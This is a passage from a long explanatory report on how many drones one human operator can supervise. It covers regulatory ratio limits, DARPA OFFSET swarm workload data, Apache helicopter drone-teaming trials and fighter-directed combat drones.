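Suppose each drone needs help once every 100 flight hours, at random, and each problem takes the operator five minutes to solve. With 10 drones, a second problem begins before the first is solved about once every 1,200 hours. With 100 drones, this happens about once every 12 hours, or roughly a hundred times as often. A company that has flown safely with 10 drones per operator has therefore learned little about how its operators would cope with 100.

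A single limit for all operations doesn't account for how much work the aircraft create. Pilots in the Oregon State studies had more difficulty with four firefighting drones than with 76 delivery drones. A national limit of 20 aircraft per pilot would have prohibited the easier operation and allowed the harder one. A lower ratio also would not have corrected the misplaced center of the Orlando show.

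With a performance test, the company must show that its operators can handle a particular number of particular aircraft. This accounts for differences between operations, but the result depends heavily on what the company chooses to test. A test in which an operator easily manages 100 healthy drones may show very little. The wording that Nilsson cites is useful because it includes emergencies.

An authority needs evidence from more than a few good pilots. If all six pilots in a trial pass, the true failure rate among similar pilots could still be as high as 39 percent, because at that rate all six would pass by luck one time in 20. If 60 pilots all pass, the upper limit falls to about 5 percent. The authority should also count unusually slow pilots, such as the one NASA's researchers excluded.

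The most informative tests would measure how long pilots take to deal with two unrelated problems at once, and compare that time with how long the second drone can safely wait. Tests should also include a failure that affects the whole fleet, such as a loss of satellite navigation, and at least one problem that triggers no alarm. They should last as long as a real shift, and pilots should not know in advance what will go wrong. Half the pilots should start with the largest fleet, so that practice does not hide the effect of adding aircraft.

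An Anzen report published by the FAA takes a similar approach to shared supervision. It uses a task analysis to determine a ratio of operators to aircraft, and it includes plans for simulations and flight tests. Analyzing the tasks first makes sense because the analysis should show which combinations of events are hardest, and therefore which to test.

Tests before approval can't include every rare event, so the FAA would also need data from daily operations. Under Part 108, companies would have to report losses of control or communication, unplanned landings, and malfunctions that take a drone into an unauthorized area. They would also record each flight's time, duration, and assigned staff. Investigators could combine these reports and records to determine how many aircraft a coordinator was supervising when something went wrong. But the FAA's summary includes nothing about how long coordinators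 take to respond or how often they intervene successfully. Without those figures, the FAA might not learn that a company's coordinators had too many drones, even after many near-accidents.

The best arrangement is probably a performance test that produces a fixed number of aircraft per pilot for each operation. Inspectors could still check compliance by counting aircraft, and a company with better automation could earn a higher limit. The approval should also specify the software version, the area and the type of work, because changing any of them can affect how often the drones need help. For example, a company that adds radio calls to its coordinators' duties should have to repeat the test even if it adds no aircraft.

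## Military swarms: one commander and 100 robots

Rules that limit the number of aircraft per pilot treat each aircraft as a separate job. Military researchers have tried to avoid this by letting one operator give an order to a whole group of robots, whose software then divides up the work. They call such a group a swarm, although people also use the word for any large number of drones. LB.ua's *Від весільного дрона до рою* (2026), a Ukrainian article, defines a swarm by the drones' ability to cooperate, whatever their number. The 500 drones in Orlando were probably not a swarm by that definition, because most show drones do not communicate with each other.

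### Giving one order to many robots

The most detailed evidence on whether one person can command a swarm comes from OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA program that began in 2017. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight* describes the goal as a set of "swarm tactics" that turn a commander's intent into instructions robots can follow, so that small infantry units could use large teams of air and ground robots in cities. The defense contractor Raytheon BBN led a team, including Oregon State University, that designed and built a system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* describes another OFFSET system, designed for one operator and more than 150 vehicles.

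The Raytheon team calls its operator the swarm commander. To inspect the outside of a building, the commander points to it and orders the tactic "Surveil." A central program, the dispatcher, assigns nearby drones with forward-facing cameras to the walls and drones with downward-facing cameras to the roof. Each drone plans its own route, climbs above the rooftops, flies to the building and descends to inspect it. Other tactics include cordoning off an area and exploring the inside of a building. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it.

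The commander can leave the choice of robots to the dispatcher, name a group, or name individual vehicles. Naming individual vehicles gives up the main advantage of group commands, and one OFFSET commander called it "not only tedious, but error prone."

The team also prepares mission plans in advance. A plan contains many tactics in several phases, and the commander starts each phase with a signal. Typically, the first phase surveys the town, the second looks for an important target, and the third secures it. One commander found that these plans took little work but were very stressful at the start, because one wrong signal could have serious consequences. The commander had no real way to amend a plan once it was under way and had to respond to anything unexpected with separate tactics.

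Newer systems can also plan the tasks. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) describes a system that combines a large language model with formal logic. In a ten-minute trial in a miniature industrial plant, two drones, four ground vehicles and two legged robots completed eight tasks made up of 33 subtasks. The software took half a second on average to assign the work. This is evidence that software can divide up work quickly, but the trial doesn't show that one person can supervise a large group, because three operators supervised the eight robots.

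### The exercise at Fort Campbell

*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports workload measurements from two commanders at OFFSET's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. The team used four models of small multirotor drone and one model of wheeled rover, costing about $750 to $3,900 each. Printed tags stood in for enemies, civilians, explosives and clues, and the robots read them with their cameras. Some tags could disable a robot by Bluetooth radio. A disabled robot could still move but could not continue its mission until a "medic" revived it.

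The commander worked in an upstairs room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander could turn, enlarge and shrink the model with two hand controllers. Robots carrying out the same tactic had the same color. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task, and showed whether its position was up to date. Sounds signaled new dangers and disabled robots, and a synthetic voice announced failed tactics.

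Both commanders had helped develop the system since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results show what experts can do and may not apply to a soldier after a short course. Although one person commanded the robots, the swarm needed many others to watch for safety, run the dispatcher and change batteries. One of these team members also told the commander which plans and tactics to use.

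On November 16, when DARPA brought visitors, the team had 91 real robots and added 30 simulated ones after the first 35 minutes. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles, so at least 12 of them were simulated. Many flew more than once, and the 103 were not necessarily all active at the same time. Oregon State University says the researchers deployed up to 250 vehicles simultaneously during the project. In the largest shift for which Adams and colleagues report workload, two commanders together deployed 110 of the team's 190 vehicles.

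### How often the commanders were overloaded

The team completed 20 shifts at the exercise, and the researchers have workload data for 12. Rain moved four of those 12 to a hotel conference room, where commanders used only simulated robots. An algorithm calculated a workload score from body sensor data every five seconds. The overload threshold was 60, as in the Wing trials.

Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3 percent) reached the overload threshold, or roughly half an hour out of 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest unbroken period was four minutes and 15 seconds. The average score was about 47, compared with 29 for the Wing pilots, although the two studies did not measure exactly the same things.

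People have summarized these figures in very different ways. Oregon State's answer to whether one person can supervise such a swarm is "Absolutely," and its summary adds that overload lasted only a few minutes at a time. A version of the university's announcement in ENN's *One Person Can Supervise 'Swarm' of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* goes further and says that the work did not cause an "undue workload." *GURU* cites the same study but stresses that workload repeatedly crossed the overload threshold. The figures support both the university's "a few minutes at a time" and *GURU*'s "repeatedly." But it would be a mistake to conclude that the number of robots caused the overload, as seven of the shifts show:

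| Shift | Commander | Vehicles available | Share of scores in overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 11, 1 p.m. | A | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| Nov. 11, 3 p.m. | A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| Nov. 13 | A | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| Nov. 16 | B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| Nov. 17, noon | B | 30 to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 6.1% |
| Nov. 18, morning | B | 27 real | 2.3% |
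| Nov. 18, afternoon | A, sharing with B | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |

On November 11, commander A was overloaded about ten times as often with 26 robots as with 80. The longest overload occurred on November 17, while the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated robots because the radio network kept failing.

The commander's tasks seem to have affected workload more than the number of vehicles did. On November 16 the team launched everything at once to impress its visitors, and the robots got in each other's way. A commander would normally wait for the robots to resolve the blockages, but commander B issued new orders to clear them. About 16 percent of workload scores were in overload during those 35 minutes, compared with less than 5 percent for the rest of the shift, when more vehicles were available.

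However, the study can't rule out an effect of the number of robots, because it did not measure visual workload. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker with the headset, so the researchers used an average value from a model of one person supervising one drone. Watching more robots should increase visual workload first, but a fixed value can't reflect that increase. Stress caused an error in the opposite direction by raising the commanders' heart and breathing rates, which made the work look more physically demanding than it was. The 3 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate.

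The university's reading holds if it means only that an expert with a support crew can launch and redirect about 100 robots, some of them simulated, without being overloaded for long. The claim about "undue workload" is harder to defend. These drones fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery, so four minutes of overload is 20 to 40 percent of a flight. Adams was more careful in The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, where she said "I'm not saying our work is a final solution" and called it a first step toward getting more data.

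### What the commander could not see

A commander who orders a tactic can follow its progress without knowing the state of each robot. At Fort Campbell, drones flew back to the launch area both after finishing a task and after being disabled by an enemy tag. The display changed the symbol of a disabled robot, but on November 16 large numbers were disabled within minutes. The highest workload score of the exercise, 70, came while commander B was trying to work out which returning robots had succeeded, which had been disabled, and what had happened to those still blocked.

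Low batteries caused a similar problem. Software detected when a drone was running low, sent it back and could assign a replacement. But people had to change the batteries by hand, and for safety they waited until many drones were on the ground before walking among them to revive the disabled ones. So although software managed the individual drones, the commander still had to know the state of the whole fleet. On November 16, Commander B was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while assessing how many robots were still active, disabled or in need of new batteries.

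The commander also had no live video. The team had tried it at earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was limited and robots often lost their connection. Inside buildings there was no connection at all. The commanders could manage without video partly because software can easily identify a printed tag. Real people and weapons are harder to recognize, and checking uncertain identifications would give a commander more work. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload.

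Sometimes the positions on the display were wrong as well. The robots communicated through a mobile phone network that needed a clear line of sight to its base station. One commander said "We were flying blind," recalling orders given when the positions were at least half a minute old.

The worst failure came on November 17, in gusts of up to 28 miles per hour. Drones of one older model began falling almost as soon as the commander launched the mission plan. The headset was not receiving any positions, and the commander could not issue orders until it did. Team members were already asking for the drones to come back. The commander restored the data after about four minutes, then began trying to recall every drone of that model. Recalling one model instead of single aircraft or the entire fleet made sense because the other models could keep flying. But the order came about six minutes after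 launch, and it depended on the same connection that had failed.

On the last afternoon, a second commander joined the first, and they divided the town between them. Commander A felt that this reduced the workload, but B felt that it increased it. B had to tell A about orders that might conflict, and when something happened near the boundary, B had to work out which of them had caused it. Neither could see the other's orders until the robots had received them. Designers of m:N operations, in which several operators share a fleet, will have to deal with the same uncertainty.

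### Displays for large groups

A swarm display can show the group as a whole, for instance as a heat map of the robots' positions. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, cite evidence that such displays can reduce workload but that operators often still need to look at individual robots to find out what is wrong with them.

*FleetScape* tries to provide both. Like the OFFSET interface, it shows a three-dimensional model on a virtual table, but its mixed-reality headset leaves the real room visible. The pilot's selected drone appears in detail, with its heading and camera view, while the others appear as simple markers. A flat map and a status board sit beside the model. The pilot can also fly the selected drone by hand while the others continue on their own, which the OFFSET commanders did not do.

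In the tests with five, 10 and 15 drones, the researchers asked pilots about the progress of the building inspection as well as the state of the drones. The separate scores, from 0 to 1, show what the pilots lost track of:

| Question | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which buildings have drones working on them? | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| How many buildings have finished surfaces? | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
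| Which building will be finished next? | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| How many drones have stopped their automatic work? | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why did they stop? | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| How many are likely to stop in the next minute? | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

As the fleet grew, pilots seemed to get better at knowing where drones were working. This may be because there were only five buildings, so with 15 drones the answer "all of them" would have been right more often. Pilots became worse at knowing why drones had stopped, which is more worrying because a pilot who doesn't know the cause can't choose the right response. The OFFSET commander also had difficulty knowing why robots had come back to the launch area.

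All the pilots used the same interface, so the study compares fleet sizes and can't show whether a virtual table works better than an ordinary screen. The pilots liked the interface and rated their intention to use it at 6 out of 7. Two suggested controlling the drones in groups, such as one group for each building, and one of those two wanted the groups color-coded. OFFSET's designers had also chosen to group drones in a similar way.

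The size of a swarm also changes during a mission as robots fail or return. Hunt and colleagues tested how such changes affect operators by showing 34 people recruited online seven-second clips of up to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its color and rate their workload. After a slight decrease in the number of drones, participants rated their workload the same as or higher than when the number had not changed. After a slight increase, they rated it the same or lower. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as workload left over from the harder clip, but people may also be slow to adjust their ratings. When the number changed by eight or more, the pattern disappeared, and accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases.

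Basing a control station on seven-second clips would be risky, and Hunt and colleagues point out that software can do most of this monitoring anyway. The more practical lesson is that a display should make sudden changes in group size obvious, especially when robots join.

An operator who sees only whether a group succeeds can also miss problems among its members. *GURU* includes simulations in which software controls teams of aircraft, and a run counts as a success if at least half of a team reaches its objective. One round of further training raised the success rate from 56 to 70 percent, but the share of runs with a collision also rose, from 2.1 to 3.9 percent.

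### Launched, carried or supervised

Reports of military swarms in 2026 often give the number of drones launched or carried, which is a poor guide to how many one person can supervise. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words in the war in Ukraine, because people routinely apply it to large Russian attacks with Shaheds, long-range drones that explode on impact. If most of those drones follow routes set before launch, an attack can involve hundreds that nobody supervises as a group.

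The number of drones carried can be just as misleading, because it doesn't show how many people are needed to control them after launch. According to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2026), the American company DZYNE has developed a swarm that launches from shipping containers, with 16 drones in a 10-foot container and up to about 100 in a 40-foot one. These are presumably the manufacturer's own figures.

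Reports from Ukrainian units give much smaller numbers for one operator. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a single pilot in charge of five bomber drones in a unit called Lasar's Group. The purpose is to save manpower, which Ukraine is short of. The figure comes from military practice, not a controlled test, but it is close to what most professional pilots in the *FleetScape* study considered realistic.

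The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes a similar system that carries cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and software plans routes that keep the drones from colliding. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which the enemy can jam. The operator can switch between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. According to the ministry, the system helped one battalion double its deliveries within a month. That figure comes from the military, and other changes that month, such as better weather or more drones, could have contributed.

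This is group control for most of the flight and separate control at the end, so the final phase limits how many drones one operator can handle. Suppose, for illustration, that each drone flies itself for 30 minutes and then needs three minutes of manual flying. The basic fan-out formula gives 30/3 + 1 = 11 drones. But if five drones arrive together, the last has to wait 12 minutes near the front, where the enemy may shoot it down. Launching them three minutes apart would avoid the queue, but the operator would still fly by hand for 15 minutes without a break, with little attention left for a drone that gets into trouble on the way.

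## Helicopter crews that direct unmanned aircraft

Unlike the Ukrainian operator who flies cargo drones by hand at the end of each trip, a military helicopter crew also has its own aircraft to fly, often close to the ground and within range of enemy fire, so it can give a drone only part of its attention. The best-documented example is the US Army's Apache, a two-seat attack helicopter. The pilot flies from the back seat, while the copilot-gunner in front operates the sensors and usually fires the weapons. Apaches have worked mainly with two types of drone, the small Shadow and the much larger Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator.

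### Five levels of interoperability

Armed forces use five levels of interoperability to describe how much of a drone someone other than its usual operator can control:

| Level | What the helicopter crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's video or other data indirectly, through another station |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control the drone's payload, such as its camera |
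| 4 | Also control where the drone flies |
| 5 | Also launch and recover the drone |

Below level 5, the crew depends on a ground team to launch and recover the drone. Below level 4, someone on the ground also decides where it flies. The U.S. Army's *Aerial MUM-T reaches new heights at DPG* describes an example of level 3, in which an Apache pilot takes over a Shadow's payload to search for a target and mark it with a laser.

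The levels describe what the crew is allowed to command, not how much work the commands take. A crew with level 4 control might steer the drone turn by turn, or give it one destination and leave the rest to the autopilot. A higher level can therefore increase or reduce the crew's work, depending on the drone's software.

### Ten Apache pilots in a simulator

In *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, Durbin and Hicks (2009) tested levels 2 to 4 for the Army Research Laboratory. Ten Apache pilots trained for two days, then flew ten simulated missions in pairs, escorting troops over Afghan terrain in daylight. A ground operator at a separate workstation flew the drone and talked to the crew over an intercom. The gunner could watch the drone's video, take over its camera or ask for control of its flight path.

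The crews rated their workload from 1 to 10 on the Bedford scale, which measures how much spare capacity a person has for other tasks. The Army wanted a rating of no more than 5 and would accept 6. The gunners' ratings averaged 2.6 and the pilots' 2.9. For similar missions without a drone, the gunners estimated 3.0 and the pilots 2.8, so the gunners thought the drone made their work slightly easier. They had one more sensor to manage, but its steep view from above made targets easier to find, and they could start looking from farther away.

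Two experienced Apache pilots who observed the missions gave much higher ratings, averaging 4.9 for the gunner and 4.3 for the pilot. Durbin and Hicks suggest that observers notice mistakes the crew misses. The crews' figures are also averages over about 30 tasks, many of them easy, while the observers gave one rating for the whole mission. The observers' average for the gunner is only just within the Army's preferred limit, and their median was 5, so at least half of those ratings were at or above the limit.

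Averages also understate how busy the crew gets at peak moments. Gunners made about 600 switch selections per mission, an average of one every eight seconds, but many came in bursts. Several crew members wrote that they could not also handle a drone while evading fire or just after meeting the enemy.

### Where the gunner looked

An eye tracker recorded what the gunner was looking at. The researchers flew only one mission without a drone for comparison:

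| Gunner's gaze | With the drone | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Right display (drone video when there was a drone) | 49% | 4% |
| Left display (mainly the tactical map) | 19% | 16% |
| Display for the helicopter's own targeting sight | 14% | 78% |
| Paper map or notes | 6% | 0% |
| Out of the window | 6% | 2% |
| Keyboard and everything else | 6% | Less than 2% |

The drone did not noticeably increase head-down time, the time a crew member spends looking inside the cockpit. The gunner already looked inside almost constantly, and the drone's video mostly replaced the picture from the helicopter's own sight. One comparison mission is not enough to show that head-down time fell, and four in five gunners felt they had looked inside slightly more than usual.

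The pilot in the back seat looked outside about 75 percent of the time, as estimated from a cockpit camera. Even if all of the gunner's few glances outside came while the pilot was looking down, neither was looking out for about 19 percent of the mission. Part of the reason may be that the pilot was also watching the drone's video. One observer noted a pilot watching it to help the gunner find targets, and half the pilots reported looking inside more than they would without a drone.

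### The work that gunners dropped

When gunners were too busy, they rarely asked the pilot to take over a task. More often, they stopped doing something. Some missed radio calls, and others let the helicopter's own sight drift until it reached the end of its travel. During the second half of a mission, one gunner skipped a check of the weapons page before firing because he or she had decided it was unnecessary.

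Gunners also reported less awareness of their own helicopter's systems, such as fuel, than pilots did. After the missions, 70 percent of the pilots rated their awareness as very high, but none of the gunners did. The simulator was partly responsible, because it lacked the helmet display that normally shows a gunner some of this information. The researchers did not collect the same ratings for flights without a drone, so they cannot show how much of the difference the drone caused.

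The most dangerous errors were about position. Several crews flew close to the targets or directly over them, although the drone should have let them stay back, and at least one came under fire as a result. A crew can see an enemy vehicle clearly without a good sense of where it is relative to the helicopter, because the picture is taken from the drone's position. The crews had level 1 situation awareness, since they perceived the target, but they did not always have level 2, which required understanding where the helicopter, drone and target were in relation to one another.

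A drone can also mark a target with a laser for the Apache's Hellfire missile, which can home in on the reflected light. This lets the helicopter fire from somewhere safer, but the missile works only within certain angles and distances. One crew fired three missiles from outside the permitted angle. Durbin and Hicks blamed limited training and poor display symbols, and the pilots asked for better cues to show where everything was.

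### What two people have to coordinate

A helicopter gunner can hand work to the pilot, while the pilot of a single-seat fighter has nobody to share it with. Pilots in the experiment changed radio frequencies, passed target locations to other units and kept track of the second helicopter. One gunner left all the flying and about 90 percent of the watch for other aircraft to the pilot.

However, eight in ten pilots said that missions with a drone needed more coordination than missions without one. Half of the gunners also reported more coordination, while three in ten reported less. Some thought they had less to discuss because both crew members could see the same video. The pilots may have noticed the extra coordination more because they had to work out when the gunner needed help and keep the helicopter in position for a sensor that the gunner was controlling.

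The ground operator was a third member of the team, but some crews made better use of that person than others. In one mission, the crew dropped from level 3 to level 2 control when its orders changed. This saved time at a busy moment because the ground operator searched the new route while the gunner prepared for the next task. Another crew kept level 3 or 4 control but let the camera drift, when the ground operator could have used it to look for targets.

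Handing over control also left crews confused about who controlled the drone and which mode it was in. One gunner asked for level 4 control and received approval but never took control, believing they already had it. Another crew had control but did not realize until after firing their first missile that the drone was in a different flight mode from the one they intended. A display that always shows who controls the camera, who controls the flight path and which mode the drone is in would help with both problems, provided that both crew members and the ground operator see the same information.

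### From the simulator to the field

Early field tests supported the pilots' view that drones improve awareness. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, two upgraded Apaches and an aircraft standing in for a drone completed nine of 12 missions in a realistic test before a production decision in September 2010. The stand-in aircraft improved the crews' awareness while they stayed in remote, safer positions.

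The Army then gave newer Apaches a radio link for controlling drones. AIN's *Latest Apache Helicopter Controls Unmanned Aircraft* (2012) reports that crews directed a Gray Eagle's flight in operational tests, whereas older Apaches could only receive streaming video. Van Riper (2014), in *Apache Manned-Unmanned Teaming Capability*, puts the new link's range at more than 50 km. At that range, a crew can examine a target long before reaching it. But a direct radio link can fail if a hill blocks it, so a helicopter that flies low to hide from the enemy may lose contact with its drone.

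*Apache-UAV teaming combines 'best capabilities of man, machine'* (Army News Service, 2014) describes how Apaches with drones also took over armed scouting from the smaller Kiowa helicopter. In an undated statement, the U.S. Army says combat experience has shown that crewed and unmanned aircraft achieve more together than separately, and that teaming shortens the time between finding a target and firing at it. The Army gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how much time crews saved or how often they took control of a drone instead of just watching its video.

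A later test, in 2019, was much less encouraging. The Army compared the newest Apache, Version 6, with the previous version in realistic mock battles. Version 6 was supposed to have better links to drones. TWZ's *This Is What The AH-64 Apache's New Extended Rotor Mast Does* describes equipment for controlling the sensors and flight paths of several Shadows and Gray Eagles, as well as the Gray Eagle's weapons. But DOT&E found that the Army could not demonstrate these improvements in an operational setting. When crews managed to connect to drones, the new system worked no better with them than the old one.

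Much of the difficulty came before takeoff, because helicopters, drones and ground stations could share video only if several organizations had matched their technical settings exactly. DOT&E also judged the cockpit controls, procedures and manuals immature. In the 2007 simulator trials, a drone was always available and the researchers had made sure it could connect. Those trials can show how a crew uses a working drone, but not the work of obtaining and connecting to one, which was the bigger obstacle in 2019.

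Version 6 was still a better helicopter. Pilots found it easier to use, and units flying it found and attacked enemy radars at 4.5 times the rate of units with the older version. DOT&E attributes this to better sensors on the helicopter, such as a receiver that locates radars from their signals. These sensors helped more with that task than the improved link to another aircraft did.

### Giving the drone a task

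At the Bundeswehr University Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces, Axel Schulte and his colleagues have long studied how a helicopter crew can direct drones without steering them. In their main approach, task-based guidance, the crew assigns a task and the drone's software plans the steps. This resembles the playbook level of supervisory control.

Suppose a crew wants to know whether a landing site is safe. With ordinary level 4 control, the gunner would send the drone to the site, choose a flight pattern, point the camera and remember to move the drone on afterward. With task-based guidance, the crew would order the drone to inspect the site before the helicopter arrives, and the drone would choose its route and camera angles and report what it found. The crew would give fewer commands, but they would have to trust the drone to carry out the task as they intended. If it inspects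 the clearing but not the tree line beside it, it may report success even though it has missed the most likely hiding place.

In *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, Mehling, Viertler and Paul of the German company ESG tested how a helicopter crew could give tasks to a drone in real flight rather than in a simulator. The amount of automation could be varied, which is useful because a crew may want to delegate a routine search completely but itself choose the drone's position when someone might shoot at it.

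The Munich researchers have also studied how a helicopter crew can share its drones with other users. In *Experimental Evaluation of Mission-Planning Support in Multi-User Manned-Unmanned Teaming Applications* (Roth and Schulte, 2022), the crew has priority, but others can request a drone. A ground unit might want a look at a bridge, for example. Without help, the crew would have to work out which drone could go, what it would have to skip and whether it could be back in time. The planning software finds and evaluates ways of fitting the request into the mission, and the crew decides. Roth and Schulte tested the software with military pilots in a helicopter simulator.

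This reduces the work of answering each request, but the crew still has to consider it, possibly during a landing. The support will be most valuable if it can also hold a request until the crew has time. Otherwise, requests for a popular drone could interrupt the crew, much as radio instructions interrupted the pilots who supervised firefighting drones.

A crew with drones on its own team must also remember where each one is. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, gave a pilot control of increasing numbers of drones and asked where particular ones were. They mainly measured how long the pilot's eyes took to respond. This is less disruptive than stopping the simulation and hiding the display, as the *FleetScape* researchers did, and it does not depend on pilots' opinions of their own awareness.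 However, a pilot may look at the right drone immediately without knowing why it has stopped.

### An assistant for an overloaded crew

Delegating tasks reduces the average workload, but a crew can still have too much to do at once. Schulte's group has therefore developed an assistant that monitors the crew as well as the mission. It infers what each person is doing from signs such as where they are looking and which controls they operate. It then compares this with the tasks that need doing and estimates whether the crew can finish in time.

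The assistant is designed to help as little as possible. It first draws attention to an urgent task that the crew seems to have missed. If the crew has noticed the task but has too much else to do, the assistant simplifies the task, for instance by preparing a plan that the crew only has to approve. It takes over the task only as a last resort. This keeps the crew involved for as long as they can cope, which should reduce the loss of awareness that comes with high automation.

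Such an assistant could have been useful in several situations in the Apache trials. It could have told the gunner who had permission for level 4 control that the ground operator was still flying the drone. It could also have warned a crew that the helicopter was about to pass over the target. The aircraft's position and control settings would be enough for these warnings, without an estimate of workload.

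The assistant's task is harder when it has to judge what a person is thinking. A gunner who stares at the drone's video for a minute may be overloaded, or may be studying a vehicle that could be carrying civilians. An interruption would help in the first case but could do harm in the second. Body sensors may not settle the question, because stress distorted the OFFSET commanders' workload scores. Stepping in too readily adds messages to the gunner's workload, but help may come too late if the assistant waits for certainty.

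With two people on board, the assistant can also suggest shifting a task from one to the other, which may be better than more automation. If the gunner is overloaded and the pilot is flying a quiet stretch of the route, it can suggest that the pilot take the radio. To do this, it has to estimate each person's workload separately, because an average for the whole crew would not show that only one of them needs help.

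### Touching a screen or speaking

Levulis, DeLucia and Kim (2018), in *Effects of Touch, Voice, and Multimodal Input, and Task Load*, tested whether spoken commands help a crew whose hands are busy. They simulated the job of an air mission commander, who leads a team of helicopters from aboard an Army Black Hawk transport helicopter. Each participant supervised two helicopters and three drones on the way to a landing zone, where the team would drop off troops. Participants classified aerial photographs from the drones, watched for instrument warnings and answered the radio. They used a touchscreen, voice commands or both, and the researchers varied the number of photographs.

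Voice alone came last on every task. Participants also reported higher workload and lower awareness with voice than with touch or the combination. Levulis and colleagues warn designers to be careful with voice control when users share communication channels. The participants already had to listen and talk on the radio, so spoken commands competed with radio communication, while touch left their voices free.

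Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018, so a modern system would probably make fewer mistakes and accept more natural phrasing. But a crew member still cannot talk to a drone and answer a radio call at the same time. In a two-person cockpit, spoken commands could also interrupt the other crew member, though hearing them might help that person keep track of the drone. A touchscreen requires a free hand and a look down, and its small buttons are hard to hit in a shaking helicopter. Offering both makes sense because the crew can use speech when their hands are busy and the touchscreen when they are on the radio.

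The differences between participants were also large. Those with better spatial ability classified more photographs (a correlation of 0.75) and responded faster to warnings. If that result holds for trained crews, who supervises the drones may matter as much as how that person gives commands. In an Apache, the seats already determine who supervises, but the crew of a larger helicopter might be able to choose.

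### What the Army is replacing in 2026

The U.S. Army is now dismantling part of the force that developed these methods. Under a reorganization announced in 2025, it is cutting 11 air cavalry squadrons, which, according to FlightGlobal, flew Apaches together with Shadows. The Army's *Letter to the Force* also ends purchases of the older AH-64D Apache and of the Gray Eagle, which it groups with "obsolete" drones.

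The Army will keep the newer AH-64E, which has the better drone link, but the helicopter will eventually work with different drones. Molinelli (2025), in *The evolution of US Army Aviation*, counts 408 AH-64Es in the active fleet and reports that the Army will not reduce that number, although it plans no purchases beyond 31 ordered in the 2025 budget. The Army also still wants drones for its ground units. In Breaking Defense's *Amid shakeup, Army plans to replace Gray Eagle and Shadow drones* (2025), an Army official set out plans to replace the Shadow in 2026 and older Gray Eagles in 2028.

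Some of the unmanned aircraft may take off from the helicopter itself. *H-60M Black Hawk Executes Rocket-Launch Of Anduril's Altius-700* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes an Army exercise in which a Black Hawk crew launched a small drone made by the defense company Anduril. The drone found a target autonomously, passed data to other aircraft and carried out a strike. Anduril has also proposed a larger autonomous aircraft to accompany Army helicopters (Novelly, 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*), but it is not an Army program.

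In 2026, Airbus plans to release HTeaming, a system for controlling drones from a helicopter. Vertical reports that it can run separately or as part of the helicopter's mission system. The separate version would be easier to add to an existing helicopter, but it would give the crew another screen to watch, and they may have to compare its map with the one already in the cockpit.

A drone launched from the helicopter avoids some of the coordination that caused trouble in 2019, because the crew doesn't have to find and connect to one that another unit is flying. It also fits awkwardly into the five levels, since the crew launches the drone but need not recover one that destroys itself in an attack. The disadvantage is that it may have no ground operator as backup. The Apache crew was able to give up control of its drone during a change of orders because someone else was ready to fly it and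 search the route. A Black Hawk crew that gets too busy will need either another station that can take over the drone or software that can safely continue without instructions.

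## Fighter pilots who direct combat drones

The pilot of a single-seat fighter must answer the radio and watch a drone without a gunner's help. The US Air Force still plans to have these pilots direct its collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), starting with the F-22 Raptor, a single-seat stealth fighter. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes an Air Force report to Congress that lists the F-16, the F-35A and two versions of the F-15 as other possibilities. Eventually the drones will also fly with the F-47, a fighter still in development.

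The first CCAs are General Atomics' FQ-42A Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44A Fury. A "Y" at the front of either name marks a test version. According to the Air & Space Forces Association's panel transcript, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, the time from contract to first flight was less than 18 months. 曾 (2026) reports in *首次！座艙中直接下達指令 美F-22空中即時指揮YFQ-44A* that the Air Force has ordered both models and wants at least 500 of these first CCAs by 2032. If each pilot can direct more drones, the Air Force needs fewer fighters in the air to use them.

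### What the pilot orders and what the drone decides

CCAs respond to what the Air Force calls intent-based commands, in which the pilot says what should happen and the drone's software works out how. Lt. Col. Matthew Borger, who helps manage these aircraft for the Air Force, said this lets one operator manage several of them while concentrating on tactical decisions. Anduril deliberately did not put "a stick and throttle in a box," its engineer Tyler Gavin told a 2026 conference covered by Aerospace America.

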